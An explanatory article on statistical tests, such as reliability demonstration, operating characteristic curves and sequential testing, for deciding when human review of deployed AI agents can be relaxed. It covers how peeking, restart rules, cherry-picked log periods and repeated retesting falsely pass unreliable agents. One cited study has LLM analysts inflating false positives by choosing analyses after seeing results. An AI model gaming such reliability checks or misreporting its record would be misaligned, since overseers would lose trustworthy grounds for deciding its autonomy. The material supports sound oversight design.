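# Sequential testing and reliability demonstration for reducing human review of deployed AI agents

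## What it means to loosen review, and how the decision can go wrong

Loosening review means letting some or all of an AI agent's actions proceed without a person checking them first. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, issuing refunds and changing settings. Many organisations have a person check those actions before they take effect. This is slow, and eventually someone asks whether the agent's record is good enough to check less. Reliability demonstration and sequential testing suit this question. Reliability demonstration is a way of deciding whether a system fails rarely enough to accept, by running it through a series of trials under rules set beforehand. In sequential testing, the tester looks at the results as they arrive and may stop once they settle the question. Manufacturers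 use such tests to accept or reject batches of goods, and defence ministries use them on equipment.

Much of the guidance on agents accepts that a good record should count but gives no numbers. The consensus from an international scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 includes a principle on human oversight under which operators can relax approval requirements if agents demonstrate reliability. Developers should base that decision on performance data, but the principle gives no figure for how much data they need or how low the failure rate must be. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar position and adds that a human authority must approve and document every increase in autonomy.

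Companies seem to be changing their minds quickly about relying on automated evaluation alone. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a July survey report, covered 157 enterprises. Two-thirds let changes to their agents go live on automated evaluation alone or were building toward it. Only one in twenty fully trusted such evaluation, and half had shipped an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), published in October, reported on the site's next survey. Among firms that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allow some production changes (code or system changes going live) on automated evaluation alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

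These figures need some caution. The August survey had 140 respondents, the two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups, and more of the August group had the final say over AI purchases (though the share also fell among those respondents, from 88% to 61%). The question also covered only releases that pass automated checks, not all of an agent's daily work. Still, opinion this unsteady suggests that firms have no agreed standard of evidence to rely on. In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI can already act on its own.

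### What a reviewer does, and what counts

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. In the simplest arrangement, the agent proposes an action, the software holds it, and a reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. To do this properly, the reviewer may have to read much more than the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools and their inputs, its plans and its exchanges with other modules, all arriving faster than most people can follow.

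Gaube and colleagues use "intervention" for anything from correcting one output to retraining the whole system. A narrower definition is more useful for statistical testing, which requires countable events. Here, an intervention is a reviewer's act of stopping, correcting or taking over from the agent. Retraining does not count because it responds to a pattern rather than a single action. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the number of reviewed actions. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for promoting agents skill by skill, uses nearly the same measure, the share of a fixed number of consecutive outputs that required a human correction.

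Other fields use different denominators for the intervention rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotics research, defines it as the share of time steps during which an intervention is active, averaged over runs. By that definition, one stop that lasts 50 steps in a run of 1,000 gives a rate of 5%, whereas a per-action count would record it as one intervention. Anyone borrowing a threshold from another field should first check which denominator it uses.

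A failure is an agent action that a fully informed reviewer would have stopped or corrected. Real reviewers are not fully informed, so they miss some failures and stop some sound actions. Suppose an agent commits four failures in a day, and its reviewer stops three of them and one sound refund. The log shows four interventions, which matches the number of failures only because the reviewer's two errors cancel out. A reviewer who approves everything produces a log with no interventions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy gives it, and recommends looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject. Every calculation on an agent's record depends on the reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of failures they notice and stop. For now it is simplest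 to assume that this rate is 100% and that reviewers never stop a sound action.

### The steps between full review and none

Review comes in degrees. Under full review, a person approves every action before it takes effect. Under sampled review, only some actions wait for approval, picked at random or because they look risky. With looser review, a person monitors the agent as it works and steps in when something looks wrong. At the loosest level, a person audits the logs afterwards, when people can only repair the damage from a failure and learn from it.

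Published schemes divide this ladder slightly differently. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), on software engineering, starts with a "shadow mode" in which the agent proposes and a human decides, then moves to human checkpoints for consequential actions only, and ends with autonomy within limited permissions. The tiers in *The Digital Apprentice* run from a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews all outputs, through a draft stage, where a person approves outputs before they have external effects, to autonomous work, where a person steps in only for exceptions. An organisation can put different actions by the same agent on different rungs. According to *From Determinism to Delegation*, most firms in regulated fields keep destructive actions behind human approval whatever else they allow. Some also place a gate, a set of criteria fixed beforehand, between rungs.

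Each reduction in review removes some protection and usually some evidence too. If a person reviews one action in ten, an agent that takes 200 actions a day yields only 20 observations a day, so the organisation needs ten weeks to collect the evidence it used to collect in one. This is a good reason to settle whether the agent is reliable enough for less review while full review is still running.

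### An acceptable rate and an unacceptable one

Suppose humans review all 200 actions an agent takes each day. Its owner has decided that a 0.5% failure rate is acceptable and a 2% rate is not. The agent would fail about once a day at 0.5% and about four times a day at 2%.

Although a single limit would be simpler, two rates show where a wrong decision starts to cause a meaningful loss. In an invented example, a check costs $1 of a reviewer's time and an uncaught failure costs $100 to fix. Full review then costs $200 a day. For the 2% agent, it prevents $400 of damage a day, so dropping it loses $200 a day. For the 0.5% agent, it prevents only $100 of damage, so keeping it wastes $100 a day. Review breaks even at a failure rate of 1%, so the decision matters little for agents close to that rate.

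The decision depends on the cost of checks and failures as well as on the agent. If checks were cheaper, or if each failure cost $1,000, both rates in the example would have to be lower. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, separates an agent's performance from the reliability of the deployed system, and evaluates an oversight policy partly by its effectiveness and cost.

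### Two ways to be wrong

The false-loosening risk is the chance that a test loosens review for an agent at the unacceptable rate. The missed-loosening risk is the chance that a test fails to loosen review for an agent at the acceptable rate. In the worked example, the owner tolerates a 5% false-loosening risk and a 10% missed-loosening risk. At the example's invented prices, these have about the same expected cost, since 5% of $200 and 10% of $100 are both $10 a day.

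The prices leave out some of the harm from each error. After a false loosening, failures reach customers and nobody counts them, so the mistake can last a long time. A missed loosening is easier to correct, because reviewed actions keep coming in, but it can make review less careful. Reviewers of an agent that fails on 0.5% of actions read about 200 actions for every failure they find, and Mitchell and colleagues write that repeated approval tends to lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

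A 5% false-loosening risk means that a bad agent has a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good, because that share also depends on how many of the tested agents are bad. Suppose a company tests 100 agents, 90 bad ones at 2% and 10 good ones at 0.5%, using a test with exactly the tolerated risks of 5% for passing a bad agent and 10% for failing a good one. On average, the company will loosen review for 4.5 bad agents and 9 good ones, so a third of the agents that pass will be bad.

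Hardware engineers call the false-loosening risk the consumer's risk and the missed-loosening risk the producer's risk. The Greek letters for these risks can confuse readers because their meaning depends on the test's starting assumption, as Truett (2013) explains in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US defence test planners. Statisticians use alpha for the error of rejecting the starting assumption when it is true. Inspectors of factory batches start by assuming that the batch is good, so their alpha is the producer's risk. Defence testers have traditionally started by assuming that the system falls short, so their alpha is the consumer's risk. Hardware handbooks mostly follow the batch inspectors' convention, while most statistics papers on tests of this kind follow the defence testers'. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of the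 Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, a British guide, even switches between the two. It defines alpha as the producer's risk and beta as the consumer's, then swaps them a page later when describing a graph. The 5% in the worked example would be beta under the inspectors' convention and alpha under the defence testers', so it is safer to name the risks in words.

### The operating characteristic curve

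The two risks describe a test at only two failure rates, while the operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing it against every true failure rate the agent could have. A perfect test's curve would stay at 100% up to some limit and then drop straight to zero. Real curves slope instead, and the Applied R&M Manual notes that a perfect test would have to run as long as the equipment's whole service life.

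A simple test shows the slope. A team reviews one day's 200 actions and loosens review if the number of failures is no higher than a fixed allowance. If each action fails independently and with the same probability, the binomial formula gives the chance of passing. With no failures allowed, an agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions passes with probability 0.995^200, or about 37%.

| Failures allowed in 200 actions | Agent at 0.5% passes | Agent at 1% passes | Agent at 2% passes |
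|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 74% | 40% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% | 24% |

Each row gives three points on one curve. The last column is the false-loosening risk, and the missed-loosening risk is 100% minus the 0.5% column. Requiring a day with no failures keeps the false-loosening risk well under 5% but rejects 63% of the agents that should pass. Allowing two failures lowers the missed-loosening risk to 8% but passes almost a quarter of the bad agents. No allowance keeps both risks low enough for the owner, so one day of review is too little. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. Truett warns that these curves apply only to a task performed repeatedly under the same conditions, and an agent's work may change from week to week.

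The middle column shows what happens inside the gap. An agent at 1% may pass or fail, largely by luck, and the owner has made no promise about it either way. People sometimes try to close the gap by setting a single limit, but this makes it impossible to keep both risks low. If the acceptable and unacceptable rates are the same, both risks refer to the same point on the curve. The false-loosening risk is the chance of passing at that point, and the missed-loosening risk is the chance of not passing. They add up to 100%, so holding the false-loosening risk to 5% forces the missed-loosening risk up to 95%.

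Agents somewhat better than the single limit also often fail the test. Truett gives the example of a system that must fail no more than 10% of the time and is tested in 50 trials. If the tester allows one failure, a system that fails 5% of the time has a 28% chance of passing. Allowing two failures raises that chance to 54%, but it also raises the chance of passing a system right at the 10% limit to about 11%.

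A narrower gap between the acceptable and unacceptable failure rates requires more trials. By Truett's figures, with both risks at 10%, it takes 86 trials to tell a system that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 20% of the time. Lowering the unacceptable rate to 15% raises the number to 288. Hardware engineers measure the gap by the discrimination ratio, which for failure rates is the unacceptable rate divided by the acceptable one. The Applied R&M Manual puts practical values between 1.5 and 3, with 2 a common choice. The ratio in the worked example is 4, which is wide by that standard, so the test is shorter but more agents fall within the gap, where the result is left to chance.

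## Demonstration tests with a fixed number of actions

Before a fixed-length demonstration test begins, the tester chooses how many actions to review and how many failures to allow. In the worked example, one day's 200 actions were too few. The same arithmetic can also be used to calculate the length of the test from the two risks the owner tolerates.

### Requiring a clean run

The simplest plan allows no failures. If an agent fails on a share p of its actions, n independent actions all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To hold the false-loosening risk to 5% for an agent that fails 2% of the time, the owner needs the smallest n for which 0.98^n is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or 148.3, so the test needs 149 actions, which take the agent about three-quarters of a day.

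A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p, which here is 150. Conversely, n clean actions exclude, at 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, limits the rule to samples larger than 30 and recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. An agent's owner should likewise ask how thoroughly the reviewers looked for failures.

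The 95% confidence holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials before seeing any results, and the trials are independent and come from the same source. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) lists these conditions for the same bound, which it uses to limit false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. A tester who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential method. The bound also does not give the probability that the agent is good or guarantee that the next 149 actions will be clean.

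Some software for supervising agents counts a person's clean approvals and stops asking once there are enough. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate the number needed. Both work for Pheo, a vendor of such software, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They solve the equation above for n, using the failure rate an operator says it will tolerate for a type of action. A 10% rate, which they suggest for documentation and tests, requires 29 clean actions. A 5% rate requires 59, 2% requires 149 and 0.5% requires 598.

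Taneja and Weber argue against the common rule of thumb that ten clean approvals are enough. At 95% confidence, ten clean actions cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. (The rule of three, an approximation that needs larger samples, would give 30%.) That figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the chance that the eleventh action will fail. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would put that chance at one in twelve. But ten trials are too few to separate a flawless agent from one that gets a quarter of its actions wrong. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that Pheo's own product still uses ten as its default for every type of action it can release from review.

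Other proposals for agents have the same weakness. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes how to build agents from written specifications, recommends 50 reruns without a failure for high-risk test scenarios, such as those involving personal data. For ordinary scenarios, it recommends ten reruns with at least nine successes. At 95% confidence, 50 reruns without a failure cannot rule out failure rates of up to 5.8%. An agent that fails an ordinary scenario one time in five has a 38% chance of passing the ten-rerun test. The paper did not test either rule.

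Requiring enough clean actions controls the false-loosening risk but not the missed-loosening risk. An agent at the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% completes 149 clean actions with probability 0.995^149, or about 47%, so more than half of such agents would fail the test even though they deserve looser review. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would need a failure rate of no more than one action in 1,400, which is one-seventh of the acceptable rate. Letting agents retake the test would help good agents pass, but it would also help bad ones.

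### Allowing a few failures

A longer test that allows some failures can satisfy both limits. The planner first finds the shortest test with no failures allowed that keeps the false-loosening risk at or below 5%, then calculates how often a good agent would pass it. If a good agent would fail too often, the planner allows one more failure, lengthens the test to keep the risk at or below 5%, and checks again.

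| Failures allowed | Actions needed | Agent at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% |
| 4 | 456 | 92% |

The test must allow at least four failures to bring the missed-loosening risk under 10%. Rounding up to 460 actions gives a false-loosening risk of 4.7% and a missed-loosening risk of 8.3%. At 200 actions a day, the test takes a little over two days.

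Hardware engineers derive their plans in the same way. The US Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments* (MIL-HDBK-781A) gives an example in which equipment should average 1,000 hours between failures and 500 hours is unacceptable, with both risks set at 20%. A test that allows no failures would take 800 hours but reject good equipment 55% of the time. Allowing one failure lengthens the test to 1,500 hours and lowers that risk to 44%. The first plan to meet both 20% limits takes 3,900 hours and allows up to five failures.

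The two plans for the worked example have these operating characteristic curves:

| True failure rate | Passes with 0 failures in 149 | Passes with up to 4 failures in 460 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 92% |
| 1% | 22% | 51% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 18% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The curves meet near 2% because the planner set both tests to reject agents there. The longer test's curve is steeper, so it passes more good agents and fewer of the very bad ones. It also passes more agents that fall between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. At the invented prices used earlier, where review breaks even at 1%, dropping review for an agent at 1.5% loses $100 a day, and the longer test would pass that agent 18% of the time. An owner who finds 18% too high would do better to lower the unacceptable rate and accept a longer test. Requiring a run with no failures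 would reduce the 18% to 11%, but it would also cut a good agent's chance of passing from 92% to 47%.

The longer test requires 311 more checks, which cost $311 and, for a good agent, prevent about half that much in damage. They also raise the good agent's chance of passing by 44 percentage points. Since each day of needless review wastes $100, the extra checks recover their cost in under four days.

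A pass on the longer test is also stronger evidence. Kaur measures the strength of a test result by comparing how likely it is under two competing hypotheses. A clean run of 149 actions is 9.6 times as likely from an agent with a 0.5% failure rate as from one with a 2% rate, and a pass on the longer test is 19.5 times as likely. In the earlier example of a company testing 90 bad agents and 10 good ones, between four and five of each would pass the clean-run test, so nearly half of the released agents would be bad. With the longer test, just under a third would be bad. The number of failures is worth recording along with the verdict, because a pass with exactly four failures is only about four times as likely from the good agent as from the bad one.

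*Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), shows the same trade-off for vehicles. With the consumer's risk at 10%, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a 58% chance of rejecting a good vehicle (the producer's risk). Allowing five failures lowers that chance to 32% but lengthens the test to 18,550 miles. The office sets no default for either risk and expects each programme to justify the levels it chooses.

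A team can get the same verdict by calculating an upper confidence bound on the failure rate and checking whether it is below the unacceptable rate. Four failures in 460 actions give an estimated failure rate of 0.87% and a 95% upper bound of 1.98%, so the agent passes. With five failures, the bound would be about 2.3% and the agent would fail. *Available Guardrails* (2026), on certifying models that may decline to answer, uses this equivalence. If a team can guess a system's true error rate, it can calculate the chance of certification before collecting any data and avoid starting a test it will probably fail. Narrowing the gap in the worked example by raising the acceptable rate from 0.5% to 1% would require about 1,270 actions, with up to 17 failures allowed, to keep the same two risks.

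### Rules for running the test

These figures are for 460 comparable actions by one unchanging agent. Hardware testers have rules that bring a real test closer to these conditions, and most of those rules also apply to AI agents.

The standard plans in the Department of Defense handbook assume a constant failure rate, so an agent under test should keep the same model, prompt, tools and permissions until the test is over. The handbook has separate methods for tracking reliability growth in equipment that engineers are still improving. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* starts its test plan by identifying the deployed agent and the versions of its components. Recording these versions also makes it easier to notice changes the owner did not make, such as a supplier's model update. Suppose an update halfway through the 460 actions raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%. The agent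 would still pass nearly a third of the time, and human review would then be reduced even though the agent was failing at the unacceptable rate.

Everyone should also agree on what counts as a failure, and who decides, before the first result comes in. Under the handbook, a failure is any primary malfunction that makes the equipment miss its specification, including a software fault. The only exceptions are errors by the test staff and faults in the test equipment or facility. Engineers cannot drop a failure from the count just because they cannot reproduce it. For an agent, a crash of the approval software would be a fault in the test facility. If the agent handles a payment system timeout badly, that should count as a failure, because timeouts are part of its normal work.

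After a test, someone can usually argue for excusing a failure. If the scorers always find a reason to excuse one, the test really allows five failures in 460 actions instead of four, and the false-loosening risk rises from 4.7% to 10%.

Test conditions should match those of the job. The handbook calls for temperature, vibration and moisture like those the equipment will meet in service, and DOT&E asks for representative users under a realistic range of conditions. When all of an agent's real work is under review, that work can serve as the test. But two days may include no month-end accounts, new customers or unusual requests. A whole week gives 1,400 actions. A test that allows 11 failures in that week would fail a good agent about 5% of the time and pass a bad one far less than 0.1% of the time. The five extra days of review therefore cover a wider range of work and lower the risk of a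 wrong result.

When live work is not available, teams must build test cases. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing systems that use AI, requires an independent set of test data that shares no items with the training data and that developers never see. The data must represent real operations, and they include situations unlike those in training. As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, including agents built on language models, but its reasons for keeping test data from developers apply equally to them.

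Teams often want to count earlier results, such as those from a benchmark or a trial with a handful of users. DOT&E advises against simply pooling such data with those from the main test. Planners should say in advance which outside data they will accept, score the failures in it by the same rules, and combine the sources with a statistical model that allows for their different conditions. This can shorten the test considerably. In the guidance's vehicle example, a Bayesian plan, which takes prior information into account, allows five failures in 8,580 miles instead of 18,550 and holds the producer's risk to 5%. The shorter test is only as sound as the earlier evidence, though, and an agent's benchmark score may be a poor predictor of its failure rate on live work.

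All these calculations also assume that actions succeed or fail independently, but one misread instruction can spoil every action in a task. If each task has m actions and the outcomes within a task have correlation ρ, n actions are equivalent to only n divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ independent ones. With ten actions to a task and a correlation of 0.1, 460 actions are equivalent to about 242 independent ones, and both risks rise. Repeating the same case adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same language model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studied failure-free tests of a nuclear plant's safety system and concluded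 that assuming independence can make the results look far too good. However, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found cases where the assumption made little or no difference. An owner who suspects strong dependence can test whole tasks instead of single actions, with acceptable and unacceptable rates restated per task.

The test has to run to the length chosen at the start, unless the agent fails a fifth time, which settles the verdict. An agent with a 2% failure rate reaches its fifth failure after 250 actions on average. Stopping at action 300 because the agent has failed only once would make it a different test with different risks. The Department of Defense handbook calls for a fixed-duration plan when the total test time must be known in advance or when the buyer wants an estimate of reliability along with the verdict. If time matters more, a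 sequential plan can often reach a verdict sooner. The handbook also warns against quoting the plan's targets as results. An agent that passes with four failures has an estimated failure rate of 0.87%, and its owner can't claim that the test proved a rate of 0.5%.

### Testing a review policy

So far the test has judged the agent alone, and a pass means the owner can loosen review. An owner might instead want to keep reviewing the riskiest cases and show that the agent and its reviewers together are reliable enough. *READY or Not*, whose authors work mostly at the AI data company Scale AI, sets out a procedure for this and tries it on medical records. The agent searches a patient's record to answer an audit question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. Under the review policy,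 the software accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

The reliability of the combination is c × a + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the clinicians' success rate on the rest. Raising the threshold sends more cases to review, which lowers c and usually raises a. The amount of review an agent needs therefore depends on both its overall accuracy and whether its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong.

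The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases and split the cases at random into two halves of 375. For each system, they used the first half to pick the threshold that required the least review while keeping estimated reliability at least five percentage points above the 76% target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the second half reached 76%. This is a fixed-length test of the policy, in which the confidence bound determines how many failures are allowed.

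The five-point margin is needed because a threshold chosen for its good results on one set of cases usually does a little worse on the next, and because a lower confidence bound is always below the estimate. If each of the 375 outcomes were simply a success or a failure, a system would need to succeed on about 80% of them for its lower bound to reach 76%. Across the range of targets tested, 95% of the policies qualified with the margin and only 46% without it.

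Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy when working alone on the first half (72.8% and 72.5%). Both qualified, but GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half).

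The size of the gap partly reflects the target chosen. Some systems use only a few distinct confidence values, so the lowest threshold that meets the target may overshoot it. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, but it needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold gave much higher reliability than the target required.

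Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. GLM-5.2 failed because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%, below the target. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, so an owner who looked only at the estimate would have approved it. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified, but its policy sent every case to a clinician and so did not reduce human review.

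No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies sent for human review. The researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no system could exceed 90% reliability at any threshold. The paper also gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Reviewers slightly less accurate than assumed would therefore disqualify GPT-5.6-Luna. The policies also select the cases that agents are least sure of, which may be harder for people as well.

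The procedure would suit an agent with the worked example's limits, but it would need more data. A reliability target of 76% allows failure on almost a quarter of cases. With 375 held-out cases, an owner could show a failure rate below 2% only if at most two of them were failures. Under READY's rules, a team that changes its policy after seeing the held-out results must also test the new policy on new cases. This takes a lot of work in a medical audit, where someone has to establish the right answer to each case, but an agent with 200 reviewed actions a day produces another 460 in less than three days.

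## How repeated looks at the data create false confidence

A fixed-length test is meant to be evaluated once, at a length chosen in advance, but an agent's record keeps growing and its owner can check it at any time. Peeking means applying such a test repeatedly as data accumulate and stopping when the results look good. Each extra look gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck.

An agent that fails on 2% of its actions has just under a 5% chance of passing any single plan from the previous section, from the 149-action test that allows no failures to the 456-action test that allows four. If an owner doesn't choose one plan in advance but loosens review as soon as the agent satisfies any of them, the chance that this agent has passed rises from 4.9% at action 149 to 7.5% at 236, 9.3% at 313, 10.7% at 386 and 11.8% at 456. Each look after the first adds less than five points because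 it includes the earlier data, so failures that kept the agent from passing before still count against it.

Recalculating the 95% upper bound after every action and stopping when it first reaches 2% or less is equivalent to this. Checking only at the end of each day is less harmful but still raises the risk to 9.8% within five days.

### How far the risk can rise

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the general pattern in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) for a researcher who tests for an effect that does not exist, repeats the test at the 5% level after each new observation, and stops at the first significant result. The table combines their figures, as reprinted in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003), with rows from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978).

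| Number of looks | False positives, measured quantities | False positives, yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The false-positive rate starts lower for yes-or-no outcomes because no result can be significant before the sixth observation. Even five identical results in a row have a 6.25% chance of occurring when both outcomes are equally likely. After that, the risk climbs in the same way. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) reproduced the yes-or-no column by simulation and found a false-positive rate of about 26% after 150 observations.

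The last row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Measured in standard errors, a running total of pure noise keeps making larger excursions from zero, and after n observations the largest are around √(2 ln ln n). This quantity grows very slowly but without limit, so the total eventually crosses any fixed threshold. This is why 1,000 looks produce a false positive only about half the time, while unlimited looks always produce one. In the worked example, a false pass with unlimited looks is certain only if the agent's true rate is exactly 2%. If the rate is higher, evidence against the agent builds up faster than the noise, and the chance of a false pass levels off below 100%.

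People who run tests often check the results before the test ends. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 of the investigators had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. Pocock also describes a lymphoma trial with five analyses. At the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. That difference would have been significant at the 5% level if only one analysis had been planned, but with five it was inconclusive.

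Recent work on AI systems finds inflation of about the same size. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) studies how a registry should decide whether to admit a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A standard significance test, repeated after every test variant, admitted up to 34.5% of useless skills. Checking a 95% interval every ten variants admitted up to 19.9%, while a fixed-length test admitted 4.9% of skills right at the limit. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated the promotion of robot control policies, checking the results every 100 trials up to 1,200. These repeated checks raised the rate of false promotions to 16.1%, about three times the intended level.

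### Waiting for a clean run

A common rule for agents builds in peeking by having the owner loosen review after 149 clean actions in a row and restart the count after each failure. An agent that fails on 2% of its actions has a 4.9% chance of passing on a single attempt, but the restarts allow unlimited attempts, so its overall chance of passing is higher.

An agent that fails on 2% of its actions can pass within 298 actions in two ways. It can complete the first 149 without a failure, which has a 4.9% chance, or it can fail on one of them and then complete the next 149 without a failure. The chance of failing on a particular action and then completing the next 149 is 0.02 × 0.98^149, or about 0.1%. That failure could be on any of the first 149 actions, and no two of these cases can happen together, so their chances add up to 14.7%. Adding the 4.9% brings the agent's total chance of passing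 to about 20%.

The risk keeps rising for as long as the owner keeps counting:

| Actions reviewed | 2% agent has passed | 0.5% agent has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 4.9% | 47% |
| 200 (one day) | 10% | 59% |
| 298 | 20% | 83% |
| 400 (two days) | 29% | 93% |
| 1,000 (five days) | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 (ten days) | 89% | over 99.9% |

With no limit, any agent that can succeed at all will eventually pass. If p is the chance that an action succeeds and N is the required number of successes in a row, the average wait is (1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) × p^N) actions. That is about 965 actions, or five days, for the 2% agent and 222 actions for the 0.5% agent. The rule holds back very bad agents, since one that fails on 5% of its actions would need about 42,000 actions, or seven months. But for agents near the failure-rate limit, the rule affects only when review ends, and only by a few days.

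Allowing restarts lets more good agents pass than requiring a single clean run, but in two days it also passes 29% of bad agents. The 460-action test takes only slightly longer and passes about as many good agents, but only 4.7% of bad ones.

The software Taneja and Weber describe works this way, resetting its count of clean approvals to zero whenever a person rejects an action. They calculate the same 965 and present it as the true number of human approvals needed to earn autonomy at a 2% tolerance. But their calculation assumes a true failure rate of 2%, so 965 is also the average number of actions the rule takes to promote an agent right at the limit. The product's default of ten clean approvals gives much less protection. An agent that fails on a quarter of its actions would reach ten in a row after 67 actions on average.

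### Choosing the best result after the fact

An owner can make the same mistake when searching past logs. An agent that fails on 2% of actions has a 1.8% chance of completing a given day of 200 actions without a failure, but a 41% chance of at least one such day in 30. Someone who searches the month's log and presents the best day as evidence has in effect run 30 tests and reported one. Misleading evidence is even easier to find if the clean stretch can start at any action. As the table above shows, five days of past work have a 65% chance of containing a clean stretch of 149 actions.

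People and AI analysts sometimes choose between analyses instead of periods. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), researchers gave eleven language models data from experiments with the treatment effect removed. Over ten rounds, each model tried different ways of adjusting the estimate and saw how significant each result was. The models' final analyses showed an effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, when the rate should have been 5%. When the models had to choose each analysis before seeing the batch of data it applied to, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. The equivalent choices for an agent's record include which customers to leave out, which failures to excuse and which date to start from.

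Retesting after a small fix is harder to recognise as peeking, because each test may be sound on its own. Suppose an agent fails the 460-action test, and its developers adjust the prompt and test the new version on fresh data, repeating this until a version passes. If the failure rate stays at 2% through every change, each version has a 4.7% chance of passing. The chance that at least one version passes is 38% within ten versions and 51% within fifteen. The developers will probably credit the pass to their latest fix, even though it didn't lower the failure rate.

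*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows this accumulation for AI systems that analyse data and are updated over time. When every proposed version is slightly worse than the limit, repeated checks at 95% confidence make it more and more likely that a bad version is eventually deployed. Checks at 99.5% confidence only slow this down. Switching tests has a similar effect. In the paper's example, two tests of whether drugs are equivalent each had a false-positive rate near 5%, but using the second whenever the first failed pushed the combined rate above 5%.

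A retest is still reasonable when a fix has worked, and refusing one would keep a good agent under review forever. But the passing result alone can't show whether the fix worked or the version was lucky. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* reports a robot policy with a recorded lead of five percentage points. A comparison found no difference, and the paper attributes the lead to selection noise, meaning that the best score among several candidates tends to be partly luck. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) applies the same reasoning within a single task, where software generates answers repeatedly and releases one when a check looks convincing. It proves that a threshold suited to one step does not control the risk over many, and compares the practice to "p-hacking", the search for a significant result by trying many analyses.

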